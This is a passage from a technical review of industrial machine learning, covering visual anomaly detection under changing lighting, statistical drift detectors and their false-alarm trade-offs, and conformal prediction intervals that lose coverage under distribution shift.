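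Roming and colleagues describe applying the augmentation factor after normalising the image, which includes subtracting an average colour. A factor of 0.8 therefore pulls every pixel towards that average, which is closer to a loss of contrast than to the dimming a weaker lamp would cause. If the average is 0.45, a dark pixel of 0.25 becomes 0.29, whereas 20% less light would make it 0.20.

SuperADD also uses a newer and larger image network, DINOv3, and processes each image in overlapping sections, so its gain over SuperAD can't be attributed to the augmentation alone. The network has about 840 million parameters, which may make it too slow for some production lines. Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues noted that none of the 2025 entries on this data reported running time or memory use. VAND (2026), the workshop behind the challenge, has since added a prize for the best balance of efficiency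 and performance.

### Where the errors remain

SuperADD scores 43 points below perfect in regular light and loses about three more when the lighting varies. Some of the 43-point shortfall comes from outlining defects imprecisely, which matters little in a plant. The three-point drop slightly understates the effect of lighting because the mixed set includes some photographs taken in regular light. Even so, improving detection in regular light would raise the average score far more than eliminating the drop from lighting changes.

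An average over eight products says little about any one of them, as SuperADD's separate results show.

| Product | Regular light | Mixed light |
|---|---|---|
| Fabric | 88.5% | 86.1% |
| Rice | 73.8% | 74.3% |
| Walnuts | 70.9% | 68.8% |
| Fruit jelly | 68.0% | 67.8% |
| Vials | 64.4% | 63.5% |
| Sheet metal | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| Wall plugs | 26.4% | 18.4% |
| Cans | 11.6% | 0.4% |

Cans and wall plugs account for almost 80% of the total loss. The other six products lose less than one point on average, and rice gains slightly. Detection on cans was poor in regular light and almost nonexistent in mixed light. Roming and colleagues report that some defects on cans in the public set are barely visible to the human eye.

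Other detectors did better on some products. ISVL scored 17.0% and 9.2% on cans, and RoBiS, the runner-up in 2025, scored about 71% on sheet metal in both kinds of light. The 2026 rules required one design with the same settings for all products, while the 2025 entrants could adjust their designs for each product. A plant that inspects only sheet metal has no reason to accept that restriction, so it should compare detectors on sheet metal.

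Public test results can also overstate performance. SuperADD scored 79.2% on the public wall-plug images but 26.4% on the hidden ones taken in regular light. That drop is far larger than any caused by lighting changes. Roming and colleagues attribute it to subtler defects in the hidden set.

Most plants care first about whether to reject a part, but fewer results are available for that decision. SuperAD's F1 for whole images was 70.2% in regular light and 74.4% in mixed light. In the public set, each product has 15 defective images and 4 to 12 good ones per lighting condition, so a detector that rejected everything would have an F1 of at least 71%. If the hidden sets have a similar mix, SuperAD's decisions were hardly better than rejecting every part.

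### Different lights and metrics favour different models

Liang and Osorio Rivera also split their results by lighting condition. Several of the best 2025 entries built on INP-Former, which summarises the normal regions of each test image in a few prototypes, reconstructs the image's features from them and flags the regions where the reconstruction is poor. It does this without a memory bank. Because the prototypes come from the test image itself, they share its lighting, which should help when the light changes.

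The table compares a version with one prototype to the default version, which has six. The results are from the public test set, for the conditions that cover all eight products. AU-PRO uses the 5% limit, and "shift 1" is a further lighting change that differs by product.

| Lighting | Image AUROC, one prototype | Image AUROC, six | AU-PRO, one prototype | AU-PRO, six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 69.7% | 68.2% | 34.4% | 32.8% |
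| Overexposed | 70.4% | 69.3% | 34.2% | 33.3% |
| Underexposed | 67.1% | 64.2% | 31.4% | 28.1% |
| Shift 1 | 64.6% | 66.5% | 30.2% | 23.5% |

The version with one prototype is better than the default at telling defective images from good ones in regular light, but the default is better under shift 1 and under shift 3, which covers seven products. The one-prototype version is better at locating defects throughout, and its lead grows from less than two points in regular light to almost seven under shift 1. Overexposure has little effect on either version, so an engineer who tested only with overexposed images would conclude that lighting hardly matters.

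Some of these differences are probably due to chance, because Liang and Osorio Rivera trained each version only once. The image sets can also be small. For a product with 15 defective and 4 good images, AUROC is calculated from only 60 pairs, so each pair changes it by 1.7 points. But the hidden test sets support the result for AU-PRO, which mixed lighting lowered by 3.2 points with one prototype and by 6.1 points with six.

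Some lighting changes understandably do more damage than others. A change in exposure makes the whole image brighter or darker, and software can largely undo it by rescaling the pixel values, unless the brightest areas have lost all detail. Moving a lamp shifts shadows and reflections, which rescaling can't undo. Zhang and colleagues found that bright reflections were among the typical causes of false alarms with SuperAD. A plant should therefore test with the changes it expects, such as a failed lamp or an open hall door, as well as with darkened copies of old photographs.

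### Viewpoint and light together

Whether a scratch shows up in a photograph depends on the camera angle as well as the light. Cao, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anomaly Detection under Complex View-Illumination Interplay*, introduced the M2AD dataset to study the two together. They placed 999 objects on a turntable and photographed each from 12 angles under 10 lighting settings, which gave 119,880 images.

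On single images, the best detector, Dinomaly, had an average AUROC of 81.3%, against 99.6% on MVTec AD. The training data included defect-free objects at every angle and under every light used in the test, so collecting such examples under all expected conditions doesn't guarantee good performance. Small defects are harder to detect when the normal images are more varied. It is unclear how much of the drop comes from this variety, because the test objects also differ from those in MVTec AD, and some of their defects cover only four pixels at the image size the detectors used.

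The test also left out the hardest images. Cao and colleagues trained separate networks on labelled defects and removed the images in which these networks could not reliably find the defect, which left about 75% of the defect images. In a plant with one camera and one lamp, no software could detect a defect that is invisible in that setup.

Taking several photographs of each part can help when lighting changes. When Cao and colleagues averaged the scores of all 120 photographs of an object, including those in which the defect was hard to see, the detector Dinomaly had an AUROC of 90.0%, or 93.0% with larger images. But another detector, RD++, got slightly worse when the number of photographs per object rose from 48 to 72.

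Averaging the scores of all the photographs of a part can hide a defect. If a scratch is visible in only 6 of 120 photographs, and those score 10 while the rest score 1, the average is 1.45, barely higher than for a good part. Using only a few combinations of angle and light, chosen to reveal the expected defects, may work better and would take less time on the line.

### Removing the shift without removing the defect

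Engineers can try to remove the effect of lighting from a detector's output instead of preparing the detector for every kind of light. *ShiftSplit-AD* tests this idea on a memory-bank detector. New light tends to change many image patches in similar ways, while a scratch affects only a few. For each patch, the method computes the difference between the patch's features and those of the nearest entry in the bank. It then splits these differences into a part that follows a few patterns common to many patches and a part concentrated in a few patches. It uses only the concentrated part to compute the anomaly score.

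In a simplified example with four patches, a good part in new light has distances of 11, 10, 12 and 10, and a scratched part in regular light has distances of 1, 2, 12 and 1. Subtracting each part's median leaves at most 1.5 for the good part and 10.5 for the scratched one. But a stain that covers the whole part might have distances of 10, 11, 10 and 12 in regular light, and subtracting the median would leave at most 1.5, the same as for the good part.

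Muhamath tested the full method on photographs of aircraft-engine blades, with changes in lighting, angle, alignment and scale between training and test. He had fixed the settings beforehand using the bottle images. The table gives the AUROC with and without the filtering.

| Test data | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Blades, all defects | 0.678 | 0.729 |
| Blades, ablation | 0.536 | 0.661 |
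| Blades, fracture | 0.591 | 0.711 |
| Blades, groove | 0.633 | 0.738 |
| Blades, breakdown | 0.889 | 0.780 |
| Four MVTec AD products, unaltered images | 0.989 | 0.913 |

Filtering improved the overall result on the blades, with a 95% interval for the improvement of 0.024 to 0.081. But it worsened detection of breakdown, the defect type the detector had previously found best. It also worsened results on the MVTec AD products, where there was no shift to remove, and made the defect maps for the bottles much less accurate.

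Defects and lighting changes can look alike statistically. Muhamath counted how many independent patterns were needed to describe 90% of the variation in an image's differences. The average was 48 for good bottles with added noise and 43 for defective bottles, so the defects followed common patterns at least as closely as the noise did. Lighting can also change locally, as when a reflection brightens a single spot, and the filter may leave that spot in place.

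A compromise that gave some weight to the common patterns scored 0.708 on the blades and 0.974 on the MVTec AD products, so it reduced both the loss on unaltered images and the gain under the shift. Muhamath advises against using the filter by default and suggests it when good parts show that a shift is causing false alarms.

Engineers need to test such a correction on known defective parts as well as good ones, because a filter that erased every defect would also stop the false alarms. They need to photograph the defective parts in the old and the new light, with and without the correction, and count how many the detector still catches. The set should include both small scratches and large, diffuse defects, because this kind of filter is most likely to remove the large, diffuse ones. A plant can build this set from its rejects and reuse it in acceptance trials.

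## Detecting drift in a running plant

Tests before deployment cover only the changes that someone expected. To detect others, engineers monitor a running model's inputs, its outputs and, once the true values are known, its errors. The errors show most directly whether the model still works, but the true values needed to calculate them often arrive late or not at all.

### Waiting for the true values

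Suppose a soft sensor's viscosity estimates normally scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 0.3 units, and then every estimate becomes 0.3 units too high. A single laboratory result can't reveal this, because errors of that size are normal. The average error across nine results has a standard error of 0.1, so it would make the offset clear. At three samples a day, collecting nine results takes three days plus the time for the last analysis. *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (2026) warns that new sampling, laboratory analysis and retraining may take hours or days in process plants, and that biased estimates can affect control, alarms and production schedules in the meantime.

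Failures are rare, so two misses in a year are weak evidence that a model has got worse. If a plant has six bearing failures a year and its model catches 90% of failures on average, the model will miss two or more in about one year out of nine by chance alone. In inspection, the plant may never learn the true values for accepted parts unless it checks a random sample of them.

### One sensor at a time

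Inputs are available immediately, so many monitors compare recent readings with a reference sample from a period when the model worked well. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test does this for one sensor. If F(x) is the share of reference readings at or below x, and G(x) is the same share for recent readings, the test uses the largest gap between the two:

D = max over x of |F(x) − G(x)|

With 100 readings in each sample, D exceeds 0.23 in about 1% of cases when nothing has changed. If 40% of the reference temperatures but only 15% of the recent ones are at or below 45 °C, D is at least 0.25, which is above this limit, and the test raises an alarm. With 10,000 readings in each sample, the limit falls to 0.023, and a shift of 6% of a standard deviation is enough to reach it. Such a shift may have no effect on the model's accuracy.

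The Wasserstein distance is the area between the two curves F and G. For samples of equal size, engineers can sort both and average the absolute differences between matching readings. If the reference readings are 44, 45 and 46 °C and the recent ones are 45, 46 and 50 °C, the distance is (1 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2 °C. It has the same unit as the sensor readings, so engineers can compare it with the process tolerance. It is also more sensitive to outliers than D. If a loose cable changed the last reading to 90 °C, the distance would rise to 15.3 °C, while D would stay at one third.

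A third measure, the Population Stability Index, sorts readings into bins and adds up (q − p) × ln(q/p), where p and q are the shares of reference and recent readings in each bin. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) calls it the dominant tool in industrial practice, usually with fixed thresholds of 0.10 and 0.25. Fixed thresholds do not adjust for sample size. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days without drift on income data with 14 features, using ten bins and a threshold of 0.2. The index raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on an average of 1.6 days with 200 records a day, and on none with 300. With 50 records, random variation alone produces an index of about 0.18.

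None of these measures can detect a change in how sensors relate to each other if each sensor's own distribution stays the same.

### Many sensors together

Principal component analysis finds the patterns in which sensors normally vary together. Engineers first scale each sensor to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on normal data, then keep the few components that account for most of the variation. For a new set of readings x, tᵢ is its position along component i, whose normal variance is λᵢ. Two statistics describe how unusual x is:

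T² = sum of tᵢ²/λᵢ over the components kept

Q = squared distance between x and its reconstruction from those components

Hotelling's T² is large when the sensor readings follow their usual pattern but lie unusually far from their averages. Q, the residual statistic, is large when the readings depart from that pattern.

For example, two thermometers on the same pipe might have readings with a correlation of 0.9. The variance of their standardized readings is 1.9 along the component on which both rise together and 0.1 along the component on which one rises as the other falls. The engineers keep only the first component. If both thermometers read three standard deviations high, T² is 9.5, above its 1% limit of about 6.6, and Q is zero. If one reads 1.5 standard deviations high and the other 1.5 low, neither reading is unusual alone and T² is zero, but Q is 4.5, which is 45 times its normal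 average.

Gao and colleagues plotted Merck's raw materials this way, and the supplier's move appeared as a shift along the first component. However, the method assumes linear relationships, and a small shift in one sensor out of 200 can disappear in the sum.

Autoencoders can also handle curved relations. Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Monitoring Method of Polymer Injection Molding Product Quality*, used one on a real run of 400 injection-moulding shots. They trained the autoencoder and a model that predicts each part's weight on the first 100 shots. A later shot counted as abnormal if its reconstruction error was more than six standard deviations above the training average, and the system raised an alarm when over 60% of the last 100 shots were abnormal. The alarm was triggered at shot 216 and, after the researchers had updated both models, again at shot 344.

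The first alarm was justified. Without updates, the weight model's typical error was about 80% higher in shots 237 to 364 than in shots 101 to 236, and it more than doubled by the end. But the rule is slow. Even if every shot became abnormal at once, the alarm would come 61 shots later. The actual delay is unknown because nobody knows exactly when the drift began. One run is also not enough to estimate a false alarm rate.

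### Model confidence

Engineers can also monitor a model's outputs, such as the share of parts it rejects or its average confidence. Jourdan and colleagues tested seven methods on ageing gas sensors, and every model lost accuracy. The methods were a support vector machine, a decision tree, k-nearest neighbours, a random forest, a neural network, an ensemble of ten networks, and a network that makes 20 predictions with different parts switched off at random.

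The researchers judged the confidence scores by their expected calibration error, which is roughly the average gap between confidence and accuracy. If a model is 90% confident on a group of predictions but only 60% of them are correct, the gap is 30 percentage points. As the sensors drifted, the gap grew least for the random forest, followed by the support vector machine and the ensemble of networks. The random forest's confidence also fell most clearly as its accuracy fell.

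This makes a drop in a random forest's confidence a plausible warning sign, as widening prediction intervals may be for a soft sensor. But Jourdan and colleagues did not set an alarm threshold or count false alarms. They call the test rig industrial, but *Assessing Machine Learning Approaches to Address IoT Sensor Drift* (2021) describes it as standing in a university laboratory. In a plant, confidence may also fall because the line has started making a difficult but normal product.

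### What inputs and outputs cannot reveal

If p(y | x) changes while p(x) stays the same, any statistic calculated from the inputs has the same distribution as before. An input monitor will then raise alarms only at its usual false-alarm rate. Monitoring predictions or confidence doesn't help, because a fixed model calculates both from the inputs.

Experiments confirm that detectors that monitor only inputs can miss concept changes. In *What Changed?* (2026), such a detector missed every pure concept change in artificial data. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* compares two versions of the detector ABCD, one that monitors inputs and one that uses a classifier's errors. When the researchers abruptly reordered the input columns, the input version had an average rank of 1.0 among 14 detectors and the error version 3.9. When they changed the correct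 labels but left the inputs alone, the input version fell to 13.1, while the error version ranked 3.6.

Accuracy estimates based on a model's confidence have the same weakness. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), they are typically too high after concept drift.

In a plant, the cause of concept drift often affects the inputs too. For example, a worn cutting edge usually raises the cutting force, so an input monitor may detect the wear if the machine has a force sensor. But if the customer tightens the standard for scratches, no sensor on the line will register the change.

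### Watching the errors

Where true values arrive quickly, engineers can monitor errors directly. ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, keeps a list of recent results, with 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for an error. After each new result, it does the following:

1. It considers different ways to split the list into an older part with n₀ results and a newer part with n₁.
2. It compares the error rates of the two parts.
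3. If they differ by more than a limit ε, it reports drift and discards the older part.

In the basic version, with n = n₀ + n₁ and a chosen false-alarm parameter δ,

ε = √[ (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) × ln(4n/δ) / 2 ]

With δ = 0.002 and 200 results in each part, ε is 0.26, so the error rate has to rise by 26 percentage points to be detected. With 2,000 results in each part, a rise of 9 points is enough. Software usually uses a tighter limit when errors are rare, but detecting small changes still takes many labelled examples. ADWIN missed 60% of the changes in one of the artificial data streams tested in *What Changed?*.

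*Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection for Efficient Batch Model Adaptation* (2026) describes the Early Drift Detection Method (EDDM), which counts the predictions between consecutive errors. EDDM calculates the mean m and standard deviation s of these counts, stores the highest value m + 2s has reached, and reports drift when the current value falls below 90% of it. Suppose errors first come 50 predictions apart on average, with a standard deviation of 50, so that m + 2s is 150. If the mean and standard deviation both fall to 42, m + 2s drops to 126, or 84% of the maximum, and EDDM reports drift.

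EDDM is prone to false alarms. It starts checking for drift after 30 errors, when the mean distance between errors still has a standard error of about 18%, so a drop of 10% from the highest value can easily occur by chance. *What Changed?* reports alarms on unchanging data at every setting tried, both for EDDM and for its predecessor DDM, which compares the current error rate with its lowest earlier level.

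Error monitors also can't distinguish a change in p(y given x) from a shift towards inputs that the model always handled badly.

### Forty-eight false alarms a day

A plant that tests 200 sensors every hour performs 4,800 tests a day. At the 1% significance level, these tests produce 48 false alarms a day on average when nothing has drifted. If the sensors are correlated, the average is the same but the alarms come in clusters.

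Engineers can reduce this number with a stricter threshold, longer windows or a persistence rule. The Bonferroni correction divides the 1% by the number of sensors, so each test uses a level of 0.005%. A persistence rule requires several alarms in a row. *Slack More, Predict Better* (2026) suggests using such a rule to trigger retraining of soft sensors.

The table shows how much these rules delay detection when one sensor shifts. The large shift is three standard errors of an hourly average, and the small shift is one. The calculation assumes normally distributed averages, independent readings and a shift that starts at the beginning of a test window.

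| Rule | False alarms per day | Average delay, large shift | Average delay, small shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly test at 1% | 48 | 1.5 hours | 17 hours |
| Two alarms in a row at 1% | 0.5 | 4 hours | 13 days |
| Three alarms in a row at 1% | 0.005 | 7 hours | 230 days |
| Hourly test at 0.005% | 0.24 | 7 hours | 37 days |
| Four-hour windows at 0.005% | 0.06 | 4 hours | 8 days |
| One-day windows at 0.005% | 0.01 | 24 hours | 30 hours |
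| Cumulative sum | 0.07 | 4.5 hours | 20 hours |

The last row shows why cumulative sums, or CUSUM, are popular for slow drift. The method takes each hourly average's deviation z from normal, in standard errors, and adds up whatever exceeds an allowance, here 0.5:

S = max(0, previous S + z − 0.5)

A second sum tracks falls in the same way. The alarm sounds when either sum passes a threshold, here 10. A deviation too small to trigger an alarm in one hour therefore carries over into the next hour's sum.

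*Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* proposes the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of alarms that are false. The procedure sorts the 200 p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k whose p-value is at most k/200 of the chosen level, and flags the sensors up to that rank. At a level of 1%, a sensor that drifts alone still needs a p-value of at most 0.005%. If 20 sensors drift together after a change of material, a p-value of at most 0.1% is enough for each, so the procedure is much more sensitive to widespread changes.

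Real plants will usually get more false alarms than the table suggests, because successive readings are not independent. A tank that is slightly warm at ten o'clock will probably still be warm at eleven. This dependence also makes a persistence rule less effective. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) set detectors to raise false alarms in 5% of runs on shuffled data. On the same real data in their original order, the detectors raised alarms in 68% to 99% of runs. Dependence between successive data points explained part of the increase, and real drift also contributed.

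A safer way to set thresholds is to replay data, in their original order, from a period without known drift. *Two-phase drift monitoring and automatic retraining (TPDM-AR) for electric load forecasting* did this with a drift-free February and chose settings that raised no alarms. However, a month without alarms doesn't guarantee a low false-alarm rate over a year, and a period with only one product provides little evidence about the others.

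### Comparing detectors

Because a detector can always raise fewer alarms by reacting later, engineers need to consider the average delay, the number of false alarms per day or week, and the share of drifts missed together. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, add a rule for repeated alarms. The first alarm within a set period after a change counts as a detection, and further alarms in that period don't count as false alarms.

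Their results for an artificial data stream with gradual drift show a strong trade-off between raising few false alarms and detecting drift quickly and reliably. For a machine that makes one part every ten seconds, ADWIN would raise a false alarm about every 27 hours, take 1.4 hours to detect a drift and miss 40% of drifts. DDM would raise a false alarm only every 28 days, but take 7.5 hours and miss 70%. The delays cover only the drifts that each detector found. In these tests, the detectors monitored the errors of a simple probabilistic classifier. When DDM monitored a decision tree instead, it raised a false alarm about every four hours, so a plant can't rely on a false alarm rate from a paper that used a different model.

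*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* compares detectors more broadly, on seven real datasets including the gas-sensor recordings. SEED and STEPD, which compare recent errors with older ones, did best overall. Most detectors did worse on gradual drift than on abrupt drift. The researchers shuffled the data before adding artificial drift and gave the detectors every true label immediately. A plant has neither advantage, so the ranking is more useful than the absolute scores.

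There is less evidence from settings closer to production. *Evaluation of Drift Detection Algorithms in the Condition Monitoring Domain* (Estaji, Götzinger and colleagues, 2025) compared detectors on synthetic signals modelled on a real manufacturing process. The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA), which gives recent readings more weight, did better on average, but the cumulative sum method (CUSUM) did better on very small drifts. In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026), all four families of detectors tested caught sensor drift on a simulated chemical plant, but only the classical family did so reliably on data from a real plant at the same false-alarm limit.

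A plant can compare drift detectors itself by adding known offsets to old recordings, kept in their original time order, and measuring how long each detector takes to react.

### Monitoring causes as well as statistics

Even a correct drift alarm doesn't establish that anything is wrong. If the average temperature of a process rises by five degrees, the line may have started a product that needs more heat, which is harmless if the training data covered that product. A new raw material may need more heat, in which case the model may need new data. Or a technician may have entered the wrong conversion setting, which someone should correct. The statistics can look the same in all three cases, but engineers can use the production schedule, purchasing records and maintenance log to distinguish them.

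Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025), in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, reviewed 94 studies that use such context for monitoring. They report that some shifts are harmless, some failures cause no detectable shift, and statistical tests used without domain knowledge raise too many alarms. Many organisations use context, but engineers often record their rules only in chat messages or personal notes, so other teams can't reuse them.

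Relying on statistics alone is risky in a steel mill. Each product has its own thickness and strength, so a new product changes the sensor readings much as a failing bearing does. Software that adapts automatically to every change may therefore learn to treat a failure as normal. Wojak-Strzelecka, Bobek and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Towards Differentiating Between Failures and Domain Shifts in Industrial Data Streams*, using a simulator based on measurements from a real cold-rolling mill.

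One method detects drift, adapts the anomaly detector and shows an expert how each sensor's influence on the detector's output has changed. In the example, the influence of one motor current reversed direction when a bearing began to fail. The expert then checks the raw signal and the repair history before deciding whether to stop the mill. The demonstration used simulated data, and the method still depends on the expert's judgment.

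Comparing sensors with each other can help distinguish a faulty sensor from a changed process. *Data-Driven Calibration and Reference-Free Drift Detection for Multi-Modal Sensor Systems* describes a method that predicts each sensor's reading from the others and applies CUSUM and EWMA to the difference between the predicted and actual readings. The method detected artificial drift in one sensor while the others stayed healthy. The comparison is less conclusive when a new product changes the relation between sensors, or when several sensors of the same age drift together.

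Records can also reveal a cause of drift before the statistics show a change. At Merck, a purchasing record could have flagged the new supplier site at the first delivery, before staff used the material. In the injection-moulding study, a water leak raised the mould temperature and made parts lighter, and their weight took about ten shots to recover after the repair. A disturbance that short could not have triggered an alarm that requires more than 60 abnormal shots out of 100, but a maintenance entry would mark the affected parts.

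Engineers can store the product, recipe, material lot, tool age and last maintenance with every reading, and keep a separate reference sample for each recipe. Maintenance can introduce faults, so they should keep alarms on after a planned change and measure more parts for a while after each recorded change. Twenty laboratory results would reveal an offset of 0.2 units in the viscosity soft sensor described earlier, but routine sampling would take almost a week to supply them.

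## Prediction intervals and their failure under drift

Suppose a soft sensor estimates a batch's viscosity at 51.2 units, and the upper control limit is 51.5. Whether the plant should accept the batch depends on how large the sensor's errors usually are, which the estimate alone does not show. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, the true viscosity is above the limit in about one case in 700, but if the standard deviation is 0.3, this happens in 16% of cases.

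A prediction interval is a range that should contain the true value with a stated probability, such as 90%. Its coverage is the share of cases in which it does. Calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so calibrated 90% intervals have a coverage of 90%. Width matters too, because an interval from 40 to 60 would cover nearly every batch without helping anyone choose between them.

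With a standard deviation of 0.3, the 90% interval is the estimate plus or minus 0.49. The plant could accept a batch if the whole interval lies within the control limits, which requires an estimate between 48.99 and 51.01, and measure the batch if the interval crosses a limit.

A 90% prediction interval that crosses a limit does not give the probability that the product will pass. *SteelAgent* (Volkov, Sultimov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that predicts the strength of steel. In one example, the prediction is 1,746 megapascals (MPa) and the 90% interval runs from 1,546 to 1,945 MPa. If the errors are normally distributed around zero, this width implies a standard deviation of about 121 MPa and an 89% chance that the steel exceeds a minimum of 1,600 MPa. The system's method for constructing the interval does not guarantee that the errors are distributed this way, so Volkov and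 colleagues want such estimates checked against real passes and failures before anyone uses them to approve steel.

### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction builds intervals from a model's past errors without assuming a bell curve. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, begin with the split version, in which α is the share of misses the user will accept:

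1. Train the model on one part of the data.
2. Use the model to predict the other part, the calibration data, and record the absolute size of each of the n errors.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For each new case, report the prediction plus or minus q.

With 99 calibration errors and α = 0.1, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so q is the 90th smallest calibration error. The error on the new case brings the total to 100. If nothing distinguishes the new case from the calibration cases, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the interval contains the true value.

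This method works for any model, although a poor one gets wide intervals. It also works with few data, but a finite 90% interval needs at least nine calibration errors, and a finite 99% interval needs at least 99. With only eight errors, the formula for a 90% interval uses the ninth smallest, which does not exist, so the only valid interval is infinitely wide.

Basic conformal prediction gives every product an interval of the same width. A common variant, conformalised quantile regression, starts from a model that predicts a lower and an upper bound for each case. The calibration data then determine how far to move both bounds. If the model predicts 49.6 to 50.6 for a batch and the correction is 0.1, the interval becomes 49.5 to 50.7.

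### What the guarantee requires

The guarantee assumes that the calibration data and the new case are exchangeable, meaning they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Drift violates this assumption because later cases differ systematically from earlier ones.

Careless splitting of the data also violates this assumption. In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) predicted the remaining life of simulated aircraft engines with 95% intervals. When they set aside whole engines for calibration, split conformal intervals covered 96% of cases from new engines. When they drew the calibration data at random, the model had already trained on other readings from the same engines, and coverage fell to 90% overall and 78% in the worst band of remaining life. The flawed intervals were about a quarter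 narrower, so they would have looked better to a buyer.

The guarantee also holds only on average across all products. If 80% of batches are a standard grade with 95% coverage and 20% are a special grade with 70%, overall coverage is 90%. Coverage may fall short where it matters most. At Merck, Gao and colleagues found that it dropped below its target near the upper control limit. A plant can calibrate each grade separately, but each grade then needs enough calibration data of its own.

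The coverage guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the plant might have drawn. For nine in ten calibration sets of 99 errors, the true coverage of the resulting intervals lies between about 85% and 94%, even without drift.

### How a bias lowers coverage

Suppose the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, and a sensor fault then makes every estimate one standard deviation too high. The 90% interval still extends 1.645 standard deviations either side of the estimate. The true value now lies inside it only if the random part of the error is between −2.645 and 0.645 standard deviations, and

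coverage = Φ(0.645) − Φ(−2.645) ≈ 74%

where Φ is again the normal distribution function. The table gives the coverage after other changes.

| Change in the errors | Coverage of the old 90% interval |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| Bias of half a standard deviation | 86% |
| Bias of one standard deviation | 74% |
| Bias of two standard deviations | 36% |
| No bias, but twice the spread | 59% |

After the fault, the interval on the operator's screen is as wide as before, because its width is based on errors from before the fault. In nearly all the misses, the true viscosity is now below the interval. This happens in 26% of cases, compared with 5% before the fault.

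Volkov and colleagues suggest tracking coverage as measurements arrive and investigating if it falls below a threshold such as 85%. They note that they cannot tell from their data how often this rule would raise false alarms. If coverage is computed over the last 50 results, the coverage of calibrated intervals with independent errors would fall below 85% by chance about 12% of the time. Counting misses also ignores the size and direction of the errors, so a plant should monitor the errors too.

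### Coverage in tests with changed conditions

Volkov and colleagues used conformalised quantile regression to produce 90% prediction intervals for the tensile strength of steel. They tested the intervals by holding out random records, then whole grades, whole families of steel and whole data sources.

| Held out for the test | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Random records | 91.0% | 378 MPa |
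| Grades | 83.1% | 357 MPa |
| Families | 76.1% | 385 MPa |
| Sources | 37.6% | 412 MPa |

On new sources, the intervals were only 9% wider than in the random test but missed almost seven times as often. The typical error of a similar model rose from 114 to 277 MPa between the same two tests, so the intervals would have had to widen by far more than 9%. The test can't show why predictions are worse on new sources, which may differ both in their steels and in how those were measured. For a plant that buys from a new supplier, the 91% is still the wrong figure to rely on.

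Lawal and colleagues compared 12 methods on seven public engineering datasets, using 95% intervals throughout. In the mild shift, the new data were skewed towards one end of the range of a variable such as temperature but still overlapped with the training data. In five of the seven severe shifts, the new data did not overlap with the training data. For example, they trained models of a power plant's output on the coolest 75% of hours and tested them on the hottest 25%. The other two severe shifts were a new type of engine fault and an air-quality sensor's first winter. The table gives average coverage for four methods. The deep ensemble combines five neural networks, and its intervals widen where the networks disagree. A Gaussian process's intervals typically widen with distance from the training data.

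| Method | No shift | Mild shift | Mild shift, worst subgroup | Severe shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 96% | 89% | 79% | 48% |
| Conformalised quantile regression | 96% | 91% | 83% | 56% |
| Deep ensemble | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 90% | 75% |

The Gaussian process achieved higher coverage partly because its intervals were very wide. Under severe shift, they averaged two-thirds of the full range of the quantity it predicted. Conformal methods based on decision trees failed because a tree gives the same prediction for every input beyond its last dividing point. Tree models trained on buildings with up to 25% glazing predicted an average heating load of 22.8 units for buildings with 40% glazing, but the true average was 25.4. Their intervals contained the true heating load for 2% to 4% of these buildings. The same thing can happen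 in factories, where random forests and boosted trees are popular, when a temperature or pressure rises above the training range.

The datasets include simulations and laboratory tests, and only the air-quality data come from a sensor in long-term use outdoors, so the exact percentages will not carry over to a plant. The large gap between results on the random test and under the severe shifts is harder to dismiss, because it appeared with every method that always gave an interval.

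### Reweighting the calibration data

If only the mix of inputs has changed, the old errors are still useful, but in different proportions. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give each calibration error a weight equal to the density ratio

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

which is how much more often the input x occurs now than in the calibration data. They then choose q so that errors up to q hold 90% of the total weight. The total includes the weight of the new case, whose unknown error they treat as infinitely large.

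Suppose 80 of 100 calibration runs were slow and 20 fast, and production has since switched to 20% slow and 80% fast. Each slow run gets a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and each fast run a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. The 20 fast runs now carry 80% of the total weight, so the calibration set provides less information than 100 equally weighted runs would. A standard estimate of the effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, here 100²/325, or about 31.

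In a test on the noise of aircraft wing sections, Tibshirani and colleagues created a covariate shift by resampling the data. Coverage fell from 90.2% to 82.2%, and reweighting with the true likelihood ratios between new and old inputs brought it back to 90.8%. Plant operators do not know these ratios, but they can estimate them by training a classifier to distinguish new inputs from old ones. This requires many new inputs but no new quality measurements.

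The method also needs enough overlap between calibration and future operating conditions. If only one of 100 calibration runs was fast and half of future runs will be, that run has a weight of 50 and the 99 slow runs have a combined weight of 50. A new fast run adds another 50, so the known errors hold only two-thirds of the total weight. No finite q reaches 90%, and the method returns an infinitely wide interval.

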